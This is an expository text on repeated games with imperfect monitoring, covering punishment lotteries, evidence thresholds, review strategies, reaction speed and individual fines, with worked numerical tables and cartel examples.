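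The discount factor, δ, affects only the combination of likelihood and severity that produces an expected loss of 2.5. At δ = 0.95, permanent defection reduces each partner's payoff by about 33 in present value, so a 7.5 per cent chance of it gives an expected loss of 2.5. At δ = 0.99, the reduction is about 173, roughly five times as large, and the chance that gives the same expected loss is 1.4 per cent, about a fifth as large.

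The remaining loss arises because the partners deter each other with a punishment that hurts them both, and they decide when to punish from a noisy signal. As long as they punish this way, they can reduce the loss only by getting a signal with a higher β relative to α.

### Shorter punishments instead of rarer ones

Each partner expects 1.75 from the lottery, but it will eventually end cooperation permanently. This matters little to a partner with δ = 0.95, who gives a payoff 133 periods away a weight of about 0.001, but it would matter a good deal to anyone who cares about the later periods for their own sake.

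The partners can instead punish every bad signal, but briefly. If they defect for T periods and then start again, the punishment is worth δᵀv at the moment it begins, since they get 0 for T periods and v after that. The lottery is worth (1 − ρ)v at the same moment. The two schemes give the same payoffs and the same incentives when

δᵀ = 1 − ρ.

The next T periods make up a share 1 − δᵀ of the discounted future, and the partners give up that share for certain instead of losing the whole future with probability ρ.

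At δ = 0.95 this requires T of about 1.52, and at δ = 0.99 about 1.45. As δ approaches 1, T approaches 1/(2β − 3α), or about 1.43. For any δ above about 0.8 the required length lies between one and two periods, but the partners can only defect for a whole number of periods. One period is too short, because at δ = 0.95 a shirker would gain 1 and lose only about 0.69. With two periods a shirker would lose about 1.25, which is more than enough, but the excess punishment lowers compliers' payoff from 1.75 to about 1.69.

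| δ | Grim trigger | ρ | Payoff with the lottery | Equivalent length T | Payoff with two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.159 | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.075 | 1.75 | 1.52 | 1.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.014 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.67 |

Rounding the punishment up to a whole number of periods lowers the partners' payoff more when the required length is further below that number. When β was 0.7 and δ was 0.9, one period of punishment reduced a shirker's payoff by 0.99, which was just too little to deter shirking. The required length is about 1.01 periods, so rounding up to two nearly doubles the punishment and lowers the partners' payoff from about 1.83 to 1.71.

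Combining the two methods removes the loss from rounding. At δ = 0.95, with β back at 0.5, the partners can defect for one period after every bad signal and hold a public lottery with a 53 per cent chance of adding a second. This yields exactly 1.75, and cooperation always resumes.

### Payoffs that support one another

The lottery and the short punishment both deter shirking by making a partner's continuation value lower after a bad signal than after a good one. At δ = 0.95, this value is 1.75 after a good signal and about 1.62 after a bad one. Any other scheme that produced the same two values would deter shirking equally well.

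Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti built a general method on this observation, first for cartels in 1986 and then for a much wider class of games. In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990), they replaced the search for strategies with a search for payoffs. Strategies are hard to search through because they can depend on everything that has happened in the game. A continuation value summarizes that history in one number per player.

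The central idea is self-generation. A set of payoffs is self-generating if the players can produce each payoff in it by choosing actions today and assigning a continuation payoff, the payoff they expect from tomorrow on, to each possible signal. Every continuation payoff must also be in the set, and no player can gain by acting differently today. Every payoff in such a set is an equilibrium payoff, because the players can produce each continuation payoff in the same way when tomorrow comes.

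With public lotteries, the partnership game needs only two payoffs, 0 and 1.75. The partners produce 0 by defecting today and promising 0 whatever the signal. They produce 1.75 by cooperating today, promising 1.75 after a good signal, and promising a lottery between 1.75 and 0 after a bad one. At δ = 0.95 a partner that complies expects

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.9 × 1.75 + 0.1 × 1.62) = 1.75,

and one that shirks expects

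0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × (0.5 × 1.75 + 0.5 × 1.62) = 1.75.

Each partner is just willing to comply, and the partners can deliver every promised payoff. Wolitzky points out that the definition must also require the set to be bounded. Otherwise players could justify any payoff today by promising a larger one tomorrow, and a still larger one the day after, without ever receiving anything.

The method also gives a way to find the best payoff without guessing the strategy. Start with a promise that may be too generous, such as 2 for ever, and work out the most the partners could earn today if they could really make it. At δ = 0.95 the promise after a bad signal must be about 0.13 lower than the promise after a good one, or the partners would shirk. If the best available promise is w, their best payoff today is therefore

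0.95w + 0.0875.

A promise of 2 supports only 1.9875, and a promise of 1.9875 supports only about 1.976. Each repetition of this calculation closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap to 1.75, so the values converge to 1.75, the only promise that supports exactly its own value.

When the partners can behave differently, each promise is a pair of payoffs, and the set is a region of the plane instead of a line segment. The outline of this region gains corners with every round. Karabegovic (2024), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring*, implemented the method for two players and tested it on the same payoff table. The program took about 64 hours to complete 17 rounds, and about ten minutes when it simplified the outline as it went.

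Her signals were much noisier, with α = 1/3 and β = 1/2. The formula for v then gives 2 − 2 = 0, because false alarms cancel the entire gain from cooperation. No symmetric scheme can sustain cooperation with such signals, however patient the partners are. Karabegovic's program also covers schemes that treat the partners differently, provided that the partners respond only to the public signal and don't randomize privately. In its results, even these schemes fail for any δ up to 0.8, and the partners can only defect.

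Pearce and colleagues also proved that the set of equilibrium payoffs never shrinks as players become more patient. This is consistent with the value of grim trigger falling towards 0, because the result concerns the whole set of equilibria and not any one strategy. More patient players can always undo the effect of their patience by using the lottery to ignore the signal some of the time.

### Why only the best and the worst

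After a bad signal at δ = 0.95, the partners need a continuation value of about 1.62. A lottery between the best equilibrium and the worst can provide that value on average, so they don't need a middling arrangement such as a spell of half-hearted cooperation. Because payoffs and incentives today depend only on the average, the partners lose nothing by using only the two extremes. Economists call this the bang-bang property. In a symmetric scheme, the only thing left to choose is the probability of switching from the best continuation to the worst after each signal.

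With two possible signals, the partners do equally well whether punishment is rare and permanent or frequent and short. The choice matters more in a cartel that watches the market price, because some low prices are stronger evidence of cheating than others. *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), a note that quotes Pearce's later summary of the cartel paper, explains why. A cartel could punish mildly over a wide range of prices or severely over a narrow one. The wide range includes prices that often occur when everyone complies, so it distinguishes cheating from compliance less reliably, and the cartel must accept more false alarms to get the same deterrence. It does better to punish only at the prices that most strongly indicate cheating, and to make that punishment as severe as it credibly can.

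The best symmetric scheme for such a cartel therefore uses only two levels of output. The firms start at one level and stay there while the price is within a specified range. When the price leaves that range, they switch to the other level and stay there while the price is within a second range. The length of the punishment therefore depends on the price and can't be known in advance, whereas Green and Porter's firms punish for a fixed number of periods. Porter had considered only fixed-length schemes, and found that a permanent price war is often best for the cartel. Permanent punishment is tolerable there, as in the lottery, because a cartel that chooses its trigger price well will seldom have to use it.

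Pearce and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, an efficient equilibrium must have an extreme continuation value after every history. Any scheme that scales the punishment to the strength of the suspicion therefore wastes some of the gains from cooperation. In these models, weak evidence usually warrants no punishment, contrary to the common intuition that a light penalty would be fair.

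*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) also keeps punishment permanent but makes it rare by waiting for evidence to build up. In the game it studies, players agree to choose among their actions at random in fixed proportions. Each sees what the others did but not the odds they used, so an honest player can have a run of choices that looks like cheating. The others run a statistical test on the record and punish for ever once it rejects the hypothesis of honest play. The paper compares this with anti-doping authorities, who follow an athlete's blood values over time and act when natural variation no longer plausibly explains them.

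Capitaine and colleagues offer two such tests. One runs continuously and keeps the chance of ever punishing an honest player below a limit the players set in advance, even over an infinite game. The lottery, by contrast, eventually punishes honest partners with certainty. But the continuous test is designed only for cheats who deviate in the same way in every period, and its threats need not be credible from every point the game might reach. The other test starts afresh with each block of periods. It deters any pattern of cheating with credible threats, but sets no overall limit on false punishment.

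### When the partners cannot share or trust the lottery

These results depend heavily on a lottery that both parties can see, and real parties may not have one. Suppose that after a bad signal at δ = 0.95 each partner instead decides privately at random, punishing with probability 0.075. Both start punishing in about 0.6 per cent of cases, and exactly one does in about 14 per cent. About 96 per cent of punishments are therefore one-sided, with one partner exploiting the other while it is still cooperating.

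The threat also loses its credibility. Under the public lottery, a partner defects because it expects the other to defect. Under a private lottery, a partner whose number calls for punishment knows that the other is probably still cooperating, so it needs another reason to punish. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, explain that a player will follow unobserved odds only if it is exactly indifferent between the actions. They create this indifference by making the player's later payoff depend on what it did. Adjusting payoffs this precisely is much harder in the partnership game, where each partner sees only a noisy signal of the other's past actions, than in their model, where players see those actions directly.

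Patient players can often do without a lottery. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that, when players can see each other's actions, a fixed sequence of actions can reproduce a lottery's payoffs. In each period the players choose the outcome that has fallen furthest short of its intended share. The sequence must also keep each player's payoff from each date onward close to the target, or someone would abandon it during a run of low payoffs.

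Lotteries can still be useful. *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games* (2010) presents a game in which, without lotteries, the set of equilibrium payoffs has gaps or dents however patient the players are, and greater patience can rule out payoffs that less patient players could reach. The two-period punishment has a milder version of this problem, since its payoff falls from 1.71 to 1.67 as δ rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Still, for the partners in the example, doing without a lottery at δ = 0.95 lowers the payoff by only 0.06 per period.

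The lottery fails in a different way if one partner draws the number and can misreport the result. Carrying on is worth 1.75 to that partner and punishment is worth 0, so it will always announce that the draw came out against punishment. Both partners can foresee this, so ρ is in effect zero and both shirk. If punishment instead enriched the punisher at the other's expense, the partner drawing the number would announce punishment every time.

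In a symmetric scheme, both partners always have the same continuation value, so making the announcer indifferent to the lottery's result would make the other partner indifferent too. The lottery would then have no effect, and the deterrent would have to come from a loss that follows every bad signal, such as a punishment of fixed length.

A better solution is to let neither partner control the draw. Fudenberg and Maskin, in *Nash and perfect equilibria of discounted repeated games*, allow for a public lottery that the players devise themselves. A jointly controlled lottery is one way to do this. Each partner picks a random number between 0 and 1, and they reveal their numbers simultaneously. They add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part of the total, and punish if the remainder is below 0.075. If they reveal 0.62 and 0.41, the remainder is 0.03 and they punish. A partner gains nothing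 by choosing its number deliberately, because the other's random number still makes every remainder equally likely. *Robust communication on networks* (2020) includes a proof that two such draws can produce any odds over a finite number of outcomes.

The partners must choose their numbers simultaneously, because one that saw the other's number first could always choose a number that avoided punishment. The draws need not be fair. *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (Solan, Solan and Solan, 2018) gives procedures that produce any desired odds from two biased coins, even if an adversary controls one of them. In one version, the adversary can prevent the procedure from ever finishing, but the record of tosses then shows which coin was at fault.

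None of these procedures helps if both partners would rather not punish. Suppose each expects the other to name 0.3 after every bad signal. The remainder is then always 0.6, which never triggers punishment, and neither partner has a reason to name a different number. The joint lottery prevents one dishonest partner from rigging the result, but two partners can still avoid punishment together, just as firms could call off a price war. A fixed two-period punishment leaves no result to misreport, but the partners could agree to waive it too.

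## How strong the evidence should be before punishing

Under the best lottery, noise costs each partner α/(β − α) per period. Dividing top and bottom by α gives

loss = 1/(β/α − 1),

so the loss depends only on the likelihood ratio β/α, which is how many times more probable a bad signal is after a defection than after compliance. A signal with α = 0.1 and β = 0.5 costs the partners 0.25. So does one with α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, although it misses 95 defections in 100. To deter shirking with the less sensitive signal, the partners need a punishment ten times as large, worth 25 units of today's payoff instead of 2.5. Severity can make up for a low detection rate. It can't make up for a low likelihood ratio, because a larger punishment hurts compliers in the same proportion as it deters cheats.

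### Choosing a threshold

Evidence often varies in strength, so the partners have to decide how strong it must be to count as a bad signal. Suppose they see a suspicion score at the end of each period. The score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 if both complied and 1 if one defected. They treat any score above a threshold as a bad signal.

In the table below, the punishment needed is the average loss that must follow a bad signal, in units of today's payoff. It equals 1/(β − α). The last column gives the lowest δ at which permanent defection is a large enough punishment.

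| Threshold | α | β | β/α | Loss per period | Punishment needed | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.7 | 1.46 | 2.9 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 0.46 | 2.9 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.16 | 7.0 | 0.17 | 7.4 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.023 | 17 | 0.06 | 47 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.0013 | 43 | 0.02 | 759 | 0.997 |

At a threshold of 3, the partners detect only about 2 per cent of defections, but the chance of a false alarm is 17 times smaller, so they lose very little. However, they need a punishment worth 47 units of payoff, which only quite patient partners have available. With a threshold of 0, the partners lose more than with a threshold of 1 and also need more patience.

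At any given threshold, the loss does not depend on δ, as before. But patience helps when stronger evidence is available, because more patient partners can use a higher threshold. Their best choice is the highest threshold at which permanent defection still deters shirking, which is about 2.5 at δ = 0.9, 2.9 at δ = 0.95 and 3.6 at δ = 0.99. The corresponding payoffs are 1.90, 1.93 and 1.96.

Partners therefore waste least if they punish rarely and harshly, on strong evidence. One obstacle is that the signal may never provide strong evidence. With only two possible signals and a likelihood ratio of 5, partners who punish each other jointly lose 0.25 however patient they are. Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), give this as part of the reason cooperation stays inefficient in a 1986 model by Roy Radner, Roger Myerson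 and Eric Maskin, in which each period of a partnership ends in success or failure. With normally distributed signals, however, a sufficiently extreme signal can be arbitrarily strong evidence of cheating, and very patient firms can come close to full collusion.

Real scores may be less reliable at the extremes. Suppose that one record in a thousand is corrupted and looks like the worst possible cheating, whatever the partners did. This hardly affects the loss at a threshold of 1 or 2. It raises the loss from 0.06 to 0.11 at a threshold of 3, and from 0.02 to 0.78 at 4, because nearly all the scores above 4 are corrupted records. The partners do best with a threshold of about 2.8, and requiring stronger evidence than that makes them worse off.

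There may also be a limit to how much the partners can hurt each other. If either can find a new partner at a loss of 10, no punishment can exceed 10. The threshold then can't go above about 2.2, and the partners lose about 0.14 however patient they are. Impatience has a similar effect, and partners with δ below about 0.65 cannot cooperate at any threshold.

### Judging several periods together

Parties can also get stronger evidence by waiting longer before deciding whether to punish. Suppose an owner employs a manager whose effort she cannot see. A bad month has probability 0.1 if he works and 0.5 if he shirks. Over 100 months, a manager who always works has 10 bad months on average, with a standard deviation of 3, while one who always shirks has about 50. If the owner punishes only when the count exceeds 19, she will seldom punish a manager who always works and will almost certainly catch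 one who always shirks.

Economists call such a rule a review strategy. Its weakness is that the manager can use up the margin for bad luck by shirking now and then. He could shirk in about 22 of the 100 months before his expected count reached the limit. Longer reviews need a proportionally smaller margin, because luck averages out. Over 10,000 periods, a margin of three standard deviations leaves room for shirking in only about 2 per cent of them.

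*Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (Radner, 1981) studies relationships that last a known number of periods. It shows that if they last long enough, an efficient arrangement can be an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than a small amount by deviating. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) extends the analysis to relationships without a fixed end. If both sides are patient enough, they can get as close as they like to efficient behaviour. Patience matters because a long review delays the punishment.

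Batching works differently in the partnership game, where both parties can shirk. Take α = 0.1 and β = 0.5 again, but suppose the partners receive a report only every two periods, containing both signals. They consider punishing only if both signals are bad, which happens with probability 0.01 if they both complied and 0.05 if one of them shirked once. The likelihood ratio is still 5, so two bad signals are no stronger evidence of a single lapse than one bad signal is without batching. Batching helps because the same threat deters shirking in both periods. Partners who comply lose about 0.25 every two periods instead of every period.

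At δ = 0.95 this scheme yields 1.87, compared with 1.75 when the partners judge each period separately. If both signals are bad, the partners must use a public lottery to switch to permanent defection with probability 0.74. Reports covering three periods would yield about 1.92, but only if δ were at least about 0.993, because three bad signals are so rare that the punishment would have to be far larger. As the partners become more patient, they can keep lengthening the interval and approach the full payoff of 2.

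They must not see the first signal early. If they saw that it was good, they would know this report could no longer lead to punishment, and both would shirk in the second period. Their earnings would also have to arrive late, because earnings reveal the signal.

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguished three changes that are equivalent under perfect monitoring: a lower interest rate, a shorter period in which the parties cannot change their actions, and a shorter delay before they receive accumulated information. Each makes one period's temptation smaller relative to the future. Under noisy monitoring, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but shortening the period or the delay can hurt it.

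Withholding information sometimes brings smaller gains. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (2025) compares public signals with signals seen only by a principal or mediator, who can commit in advance to how to use them. Keeping the signals private makes review strategies possible. But if the signals distinguish one party's deviations from another's, then as the parties become more patient, the inefficiency shrinks at essentially the same rate whether the signals are public or private. Delay accomplishes so much in the partnership game because the shared signal there does not distinguish one partner's deviations from the other's.

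### Why reacting faster can destroy cooperation

Under perfect observation, parties who can respond at once find it easier to deter cheating, because a defector has less time to profit before punishment begins. But when observation is noisy, responding at once also means acting on less evidence.

Suppose that evidence in the partnership game accumulates steadily. Over a period of length Δ, a defection adds Δ to the average suspicion score, while the random part of the score has a standard deviation of √Δ. When the partners make decisions four times as often, each defection gains a quarter as much but moves the score by half as many standard deviations. The next table gives the best payoff per unit of time that the partners can reach if they always act alike, with a discount factor of 0.95 per unit of time.

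| Time between decisions | δ between decisions | Shift in the score, in standard deviations | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 | 5 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 2 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.93 |
| 1/4 | 0.987 | 0.5 | 1.69 |
| 1/16 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 1.09 |
| 1/36 | 0.999 | 0.17 | 0 |

Partners who rarely make decisions cannot cooperate, because a defector gains for too long before anyone responds. Cooperation also fails when partners decide very often, because they would have to punish only extreme scores to keep false alarms from wiping out the gains, and a short defection makes an extreme score so little more likely that even permanent punishment would not deter it. If they lowered the threshold enough to deter defection, they would punish compliers so often that no gains from cooperation would remain.

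Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved that when two firms make an identical product and see only the market price, the most they can earn falls to the Cournot profit as the time between output decisions goes to zero. The result requires that information arrive continuously, without sudden events, that firms be able to change output quickly, and that the price depend only on total output. Under the paper's main assumptions about costs, it holds even if the firms use different strategies or pay each other.

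In one numerical example, with an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, firms that adjust output 100 times a year can earn at most 1.5 per cent more than under Cournot competition, while sharing the monopoly profit would earn them 12.5 per cent more. Firms still cannot collude in a version of the model where prices move gradually, even though anyone looking at a price chart could tell whether they were colluding. Months of low prices would show that the arrangement had failed, but each firm decides from moment to moment whether to overproduce, and a moment's extra output barely moves the price.

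Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why neither firm would stick to an agreement to ignore daily prices and judge only the monthly average. After a good first fortnight, a firm can safely produce more, since a price war has become unlikely. After a bad one, it would have to cut back to avoid a price war, but its rival would also cut back and bear part of the cost. Each firm therefore gains by overproducing from the beginning. An employer reviewing a single manager does not face this problem, because the manager has no rival to help make up for a bad start.

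A 1992 theorem of Kandori's, which Wolitzky presents, implies that adding noise to a public signal never enlarges the set of payoffs the parties can reach when they have public lotteries. Faster information still does harm because the parties can act on it before the evidence is complete, which gives each of them more ways to cheat. The limit on collusion depends on whichever is less frequent, the firms' chances to act or the arrival of data. Firms that adjust output every hour could still collude by relying on an industry survey that an independent agency publishes at fixed intervals.

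Firms that could openly choose how often to adjust output would settle on an intermediate frequency. If they chose in secret, each would want to adjust as often as possible to react to prices, and together they would make collusion impossible.

The lysine cartel, which fixed the price of an animal-feed additive in the 1990s, changed its methods in a way that fits the theory. Its members first agreed on a target price, but when the price fell short, they accused one another and could not establish who was responsible. They then had their trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and a company that had sold more than its allotment had to buy from those that had sold less. The new system replaced a continuous stream of prices with monthly totals, but it also showed who had oversold, so we cannot tell from this case how much the slower reporting contributed.

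Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo isolate the effect of timing better with a laboratory experiment in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*. Subjects played a repeated Cournot game with noisy prices, and the experiment varied how long they had to wait before changing output. Quick reactions no longer helped subjects collude when monitoring was imperfect.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz's theorem covers only strategies that depend on the public price alone. A firm can also randomize its output and take its own past choices into account when it interprets the price. Sannikov and Skrzypacz thought that such private strategies would not help, but could not prove it. According to Wolitzky's lectures, David Rahman showed in 2014 that such strategies can make collusion possible.

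### News that arrives as events

The damage from fast reactions also depends on the form of the evidence. Suppose the partners' only evidence is an occasional breakdown, which occurs at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time if both work and 0.5 if one shirks. Over a very short period, α is about 0.1Δ and β about 0.5Δ. Both shrink as Δ does, but β/α stays at 5. The partners can respond immediately to each breakdown and lose only 0.25, as they did with the two-valued signal. In Wolitzky's version of this case, cooperation survives arbitrarily fast reactions as long as the interest rate is below twice the breakdown rate under shirking minus three times the rate under compliance. Here that limit is 0.7 per unit of time, so even very impatient partners can cooperate.

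Now suppose the evidence consists of breakthroughs, which occur at a rate of 0.5 if both partners work and 0.1 if one shirks. The bad signal is a period without a breakthrough. Over a period of 0.1, this happens 95 per cent of the time if both work and 99 per cent if one shirks, so the likelihood ratio is barely above 1. Punishing on this evidence would reduce compliers' payoffs by about 25 per period, when they have only 2 to lose. No amount of patience makes cooperation possible if the partners judge each such period separately and always act alike. If they could act and review the evidence only every 4 units of time, a lack of breakthroughs would be stronger evidence of shirking, and they could earn about 1.75.

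A party that punishes at once should do so in response to events that are much more likely after cheating. The absence of good news becomes informative only over a longer period. Pearce and colleagues first drew this contrast in their 1991 paper.

### A general limit on incentives

Thresholds, batches and reaction times all change how much a party can gain from the future by complying today. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, found a limit on this that applies to every Nash equilibrium, whether the signals are public or private:

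gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs].

If a proposed pattern of play violates this inequality, some party can profit by deviating, and no choice of trigger or punishment will make the pattern an equilibrium.

The gain on the left is the average amount per period that a party would earn from a given deviation, such as defecting whenever it should cooperate, if its future treatment did not change. The average covers the whole relationship, with later periods counting for less. The gain is close to 1 when the partners in the partnership game cooperate nearly all the time.

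On the right, δ/(1 − δ) measures patience. It is 19 at δ = 0.95 and 99 at δ = 0.99.

Detectability measures how far the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. To calculate it, take the proportional change in each signal's probability, square it, and average the squares using the probabilities under compliance. With one good and one bad signal, this gives

detectability = (β − α)²/[α(1 − α)],

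or about 1.78 when α = 0.1 and β = 0.5. A perfect signal would make it infinite.

The last term is the variance of the party's own payoff over the relationship when everyone follows the equilibrium. When monitoring is noisy, this variance cannot be zero if the parties are to resist the temptation to cheat, because the punishments that deter cheating sometimes fall on parties who complied.

For example, suppose the partners mix mutual cooperation with spells of mutual defection. At δ = 0.95, the inequality implies that defection must take up at least 0.7 per cent of the relationship, in discounted terms. Under the best lottery, it takes up 12.5 per cent. The limit is loose because it allows for any way of distributing the signals, including one in which a mediator sees them all and tells each party only what to do next.

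The proof tracks how payoffs vary over time. A party's continuation value must vary with today's signal to deter a current deviation, and it must vary more when the gain from deviating is larger or the signal is weaker. This variation must soon appear in actual payoffs, because discounting makes distant payoffs nearly worthless. Summing these requirements across all periods gives a minimum variance of payoffs over the whole relationship.

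Incentives grow in proportion to the square root of δ/(1 − δ), the weight of payoffs from the next period onward relative to today's. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, explains why with a review strategy. A review can usefully last about 1/(1 − δ) periods, or 100 at δ = 0.99. With α = 0.1, the number of bad signals in 100 periods has a standard deviation of 3, so one more bad signal has at most about a 13 per cent chance of changing the result. At δ = 0.9999 the review can last 10,000 periods and a hundred times as much future payoff is at stake, but the chance that one signal changes the result falls to about 1.3 per cent, so incentives become only ten times stronger. A party could make the whole result depend on one period's signal, but it would then have little left to deter cheating in the other periods.

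Cooperation is impossible if detectability is very small compared with 1 − δ. Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved that if detectability is much larger than 1 − δ, the parties can reach nearly every payoff combination that improves on the single game's equilibria, provided that they all see a separate signal of each party's conduct and no signal is too rare. Their paper *Repeated games with many players* shows that in large groups where noise affects each member independently, cooperation is impossible if the information the signals can carry per member is much smaller than the discount rate.

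As parties act more often, detectability and 1 − δ both shrink roughly in proportion to the time between decisions. The general limit therefore does not rule out cooperation between fast-moving parties, and Wolitzky notes that some cooperation is typically possible. The two firms that see only a market price fail to cooperate because of an additional problem, which is that a low price does not indicate which of them overproduced.

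## Punishing the suspect instead of everyone

Detecting a defection means finding out that somebody defected, and attributing it means finding out who. In the partnership game so far, a bad signal has helped the partners detect shirking but not attribute it, because shirking by either partner raises the signal's probability by the same amount. Punishment has therefore had to fall on both partners, as it does on firms in a price war. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, each partner loses 0.25 per period as a result, however patient they are. If they had separate evidence about each partner, they could avoid this loss entirely.

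### Why one shared signal hurts both partners

Suppose the partners replace joint punishment with money, so that the first partner pays the second 2.5 after a bad signal. The first partner is now willing to work, because shirking would gain it 1 but raise its chance of paying by 0.4, an expected cost of 1. But the second partner has more reason to shirk. It would gain the usual 1 and also raise its chance of collecting 2.5 by 0.4, which is worth another 1.

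Deterring both partners requires that a bad signal leave each of them 2.5 worse off than a good one, or 5 in total. A payment from one to the other cannot do this, because it leaves their total unchanged. They could both pay an outsider, such as a charity, but each would still lose 0.25 per period.

*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) proves that in some partnerships every equilibrium involves such a loss. Two partners each choose how much effort to put in, and the sum of their efforts is the probability that a project succeeds. Both see whether it succeeded, but not how hard the other worked. In one version, each could earn about 0.36 per period if they chose their efforts for their joint benefit, and each earns about 0.27 if they meet only once. In the repeated game, each can average at most 0.30, even if both are extremely patient.

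They reach 0.30 by working so hard that success is certain. A failure then proves that somebody slacked, so they can threaten to end cooperation permanently without risking a false alarm. But the burden of the extra effort is greater than the gain from it.

Radner and colleagues explain that an owner and a manager can avoid this problem when only the manager's conduct is hidden. A party whose conduct is hidden must do better after good results than after bad ones. The owner can therefore pay the manager more after a good result and less after a bad one, without changing the total. When both parties' conduct is hidden, both must do better after the same good result, so their average must be below the most they could earn.

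### A fine that costs nothing on average

Now suppose the partners see a separate signal about each of them. Each signal has α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, and its errors are independent of the other's. Wolitzky describes a simple scheme for this case. Both partners work in every period, and a partner whose signal is bad pays the other

1/(β − α) = 2.5.

If a partner refuses to pay, both defect for ever.

A partner that works gets a bad signal one time in ten, so it pays 0.25 per period on average. It also receives 0.25 on average, because the other partner gets a bad signal equally often. The fines cancel on average, so both earn the full 2. A partner that shirks gains 1, but its average payment rises from 0.25 to 1.25, so it gains nothing overall.

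The partners must also be willing to pay. Paying costs 2.5 now and preserves a payoff of 2 in every later period, so it is worthwhile when

2.5 ≤ 2(δ + δ² + …) = 2δ/(1 − δ),

that is, when δ ≥ 5/9, or about 0.56. For other signals the condition is δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2(β − α)). Wolitzky's slides state a looser condition, which would require only δ > 0.2 here, because it does not discount the lost cooperation for starting a period later.

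| α | β | Best payoff with joint punishment | Fine | Payoff with fines | Lowest δ for fines | Average fines a complier pays per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.75 | 25 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |

Fines support full cooperation even with the signals in the last row, which are too noisy for joint punishment. The likelihood ratio, which determined the loss under joint punishment, no longer affects the partners' average payoff. Weaker evidence only means that the fine must be larger, which requires more patient partners.

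A fine can also be larger than necessary without reducing the average payoff, whereas any excess in joint punishment lowers compliers' payoffs. Raising the fine from 2.5 to 5 leaves the average at 2 and is more than enough to deter shirking, though partners will then pay only if δ is at least 5/7, or about 0.71.

The lysine cartel's forced purchases between members were a similar kind of transfer, and they depended on having figures for each company.

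Partners who have only a shared signal can sometimes pay for evidence about individuals. In *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002) consider two partners who could earn 1 each but can average only 0.5 each if they see only their joint output. The paper then lets each partner pay to observe the other's action exactly. Checking every period might cost more than it is worth, so each partner checks in one randomly chosen period of a long block.

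A partner could skip a check to save its cost and simply report that the other had worked. To prevent this, the observed partner departs from its normal action in a secret, randomly chosen period. At the end of the block, both partners simultaneously report what they did and what they saw. If the reports clash, nobody can tell whether the observed partner shirked or the observer failed to look, so the strategies punish both. Because the checks are accurate, reports never clash when both partners follow the rules, and neither is punished. If the partners are patient enough, they can use blocks so long that the cost of checking per period is very small.

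### What the evidence must distinguish

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, worked out how good public evidence has to be in general. A folk theorem shows that patient parties can sustain almost any reasonable outcome. Here, a reasonable outcome is any combination of payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each party more than it could secure if all the others acted against it. In the partnership game, each partner can secure 0 by always defecting.

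Their central condition is that, for each pair of parties, there are ways of playing the game from which no deviation by one party gives the same odds over public results as a deviation by the other. A signal with only two values fails this test in the partnership game, and would do so even if one partner's shirking were easier to detect. If the second partner's shirking raised the chance of a bad signal to 0.7 instead of 0.5, that partner could shirk two-thirds of the time and produce the same odds as the first partner does by always shirking.

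A third possible result can be enough to identify which partner probably shirked. Suppose a joint project can end well, late or with faults. When both partners work, it is late 5 per cent of the time and faulty 5 per cent of the time. If the partner in charge of the schedule shirks, it is late 35 per cent of the time and faulty 15 per cent. If the partner in charge of quality shirks, it is late 15 per cent of the time and faulty 35 per cent. In either case half of all projects go wrong, as they did with the shared signal.

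The partners can now agree that the scheduler pays the quality controller a fine of 5 after a late project, and that the quality controller pays the scheduler the same fine after a faulty one. If the scheduler shirks, its chance of paying rises by 0.30 and its chance of being paid rises by 0.10, so the expected loss cancels the gain of 1 from shirking. If both comply, each pays as often as it collects and earns 2 on average. A late project would not prove that the scheduler had shirked. Even if one partner had certainly shirked, and each was equally likely to have done so, the probability that it was the scheduler would be only 70 per cent.

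If the scheduler's shirking instead produced 25.5 per cent late projects and 24.5 per cent faulty ones, and the other partner's shirking produced the reverse, the fine would have to be 100 and δ at least 0.98. With an exactly even split, no fine would work. The theorem requires only that the evidence distinguish the parties, however slightly, because it allows them to be as patient as necessary.

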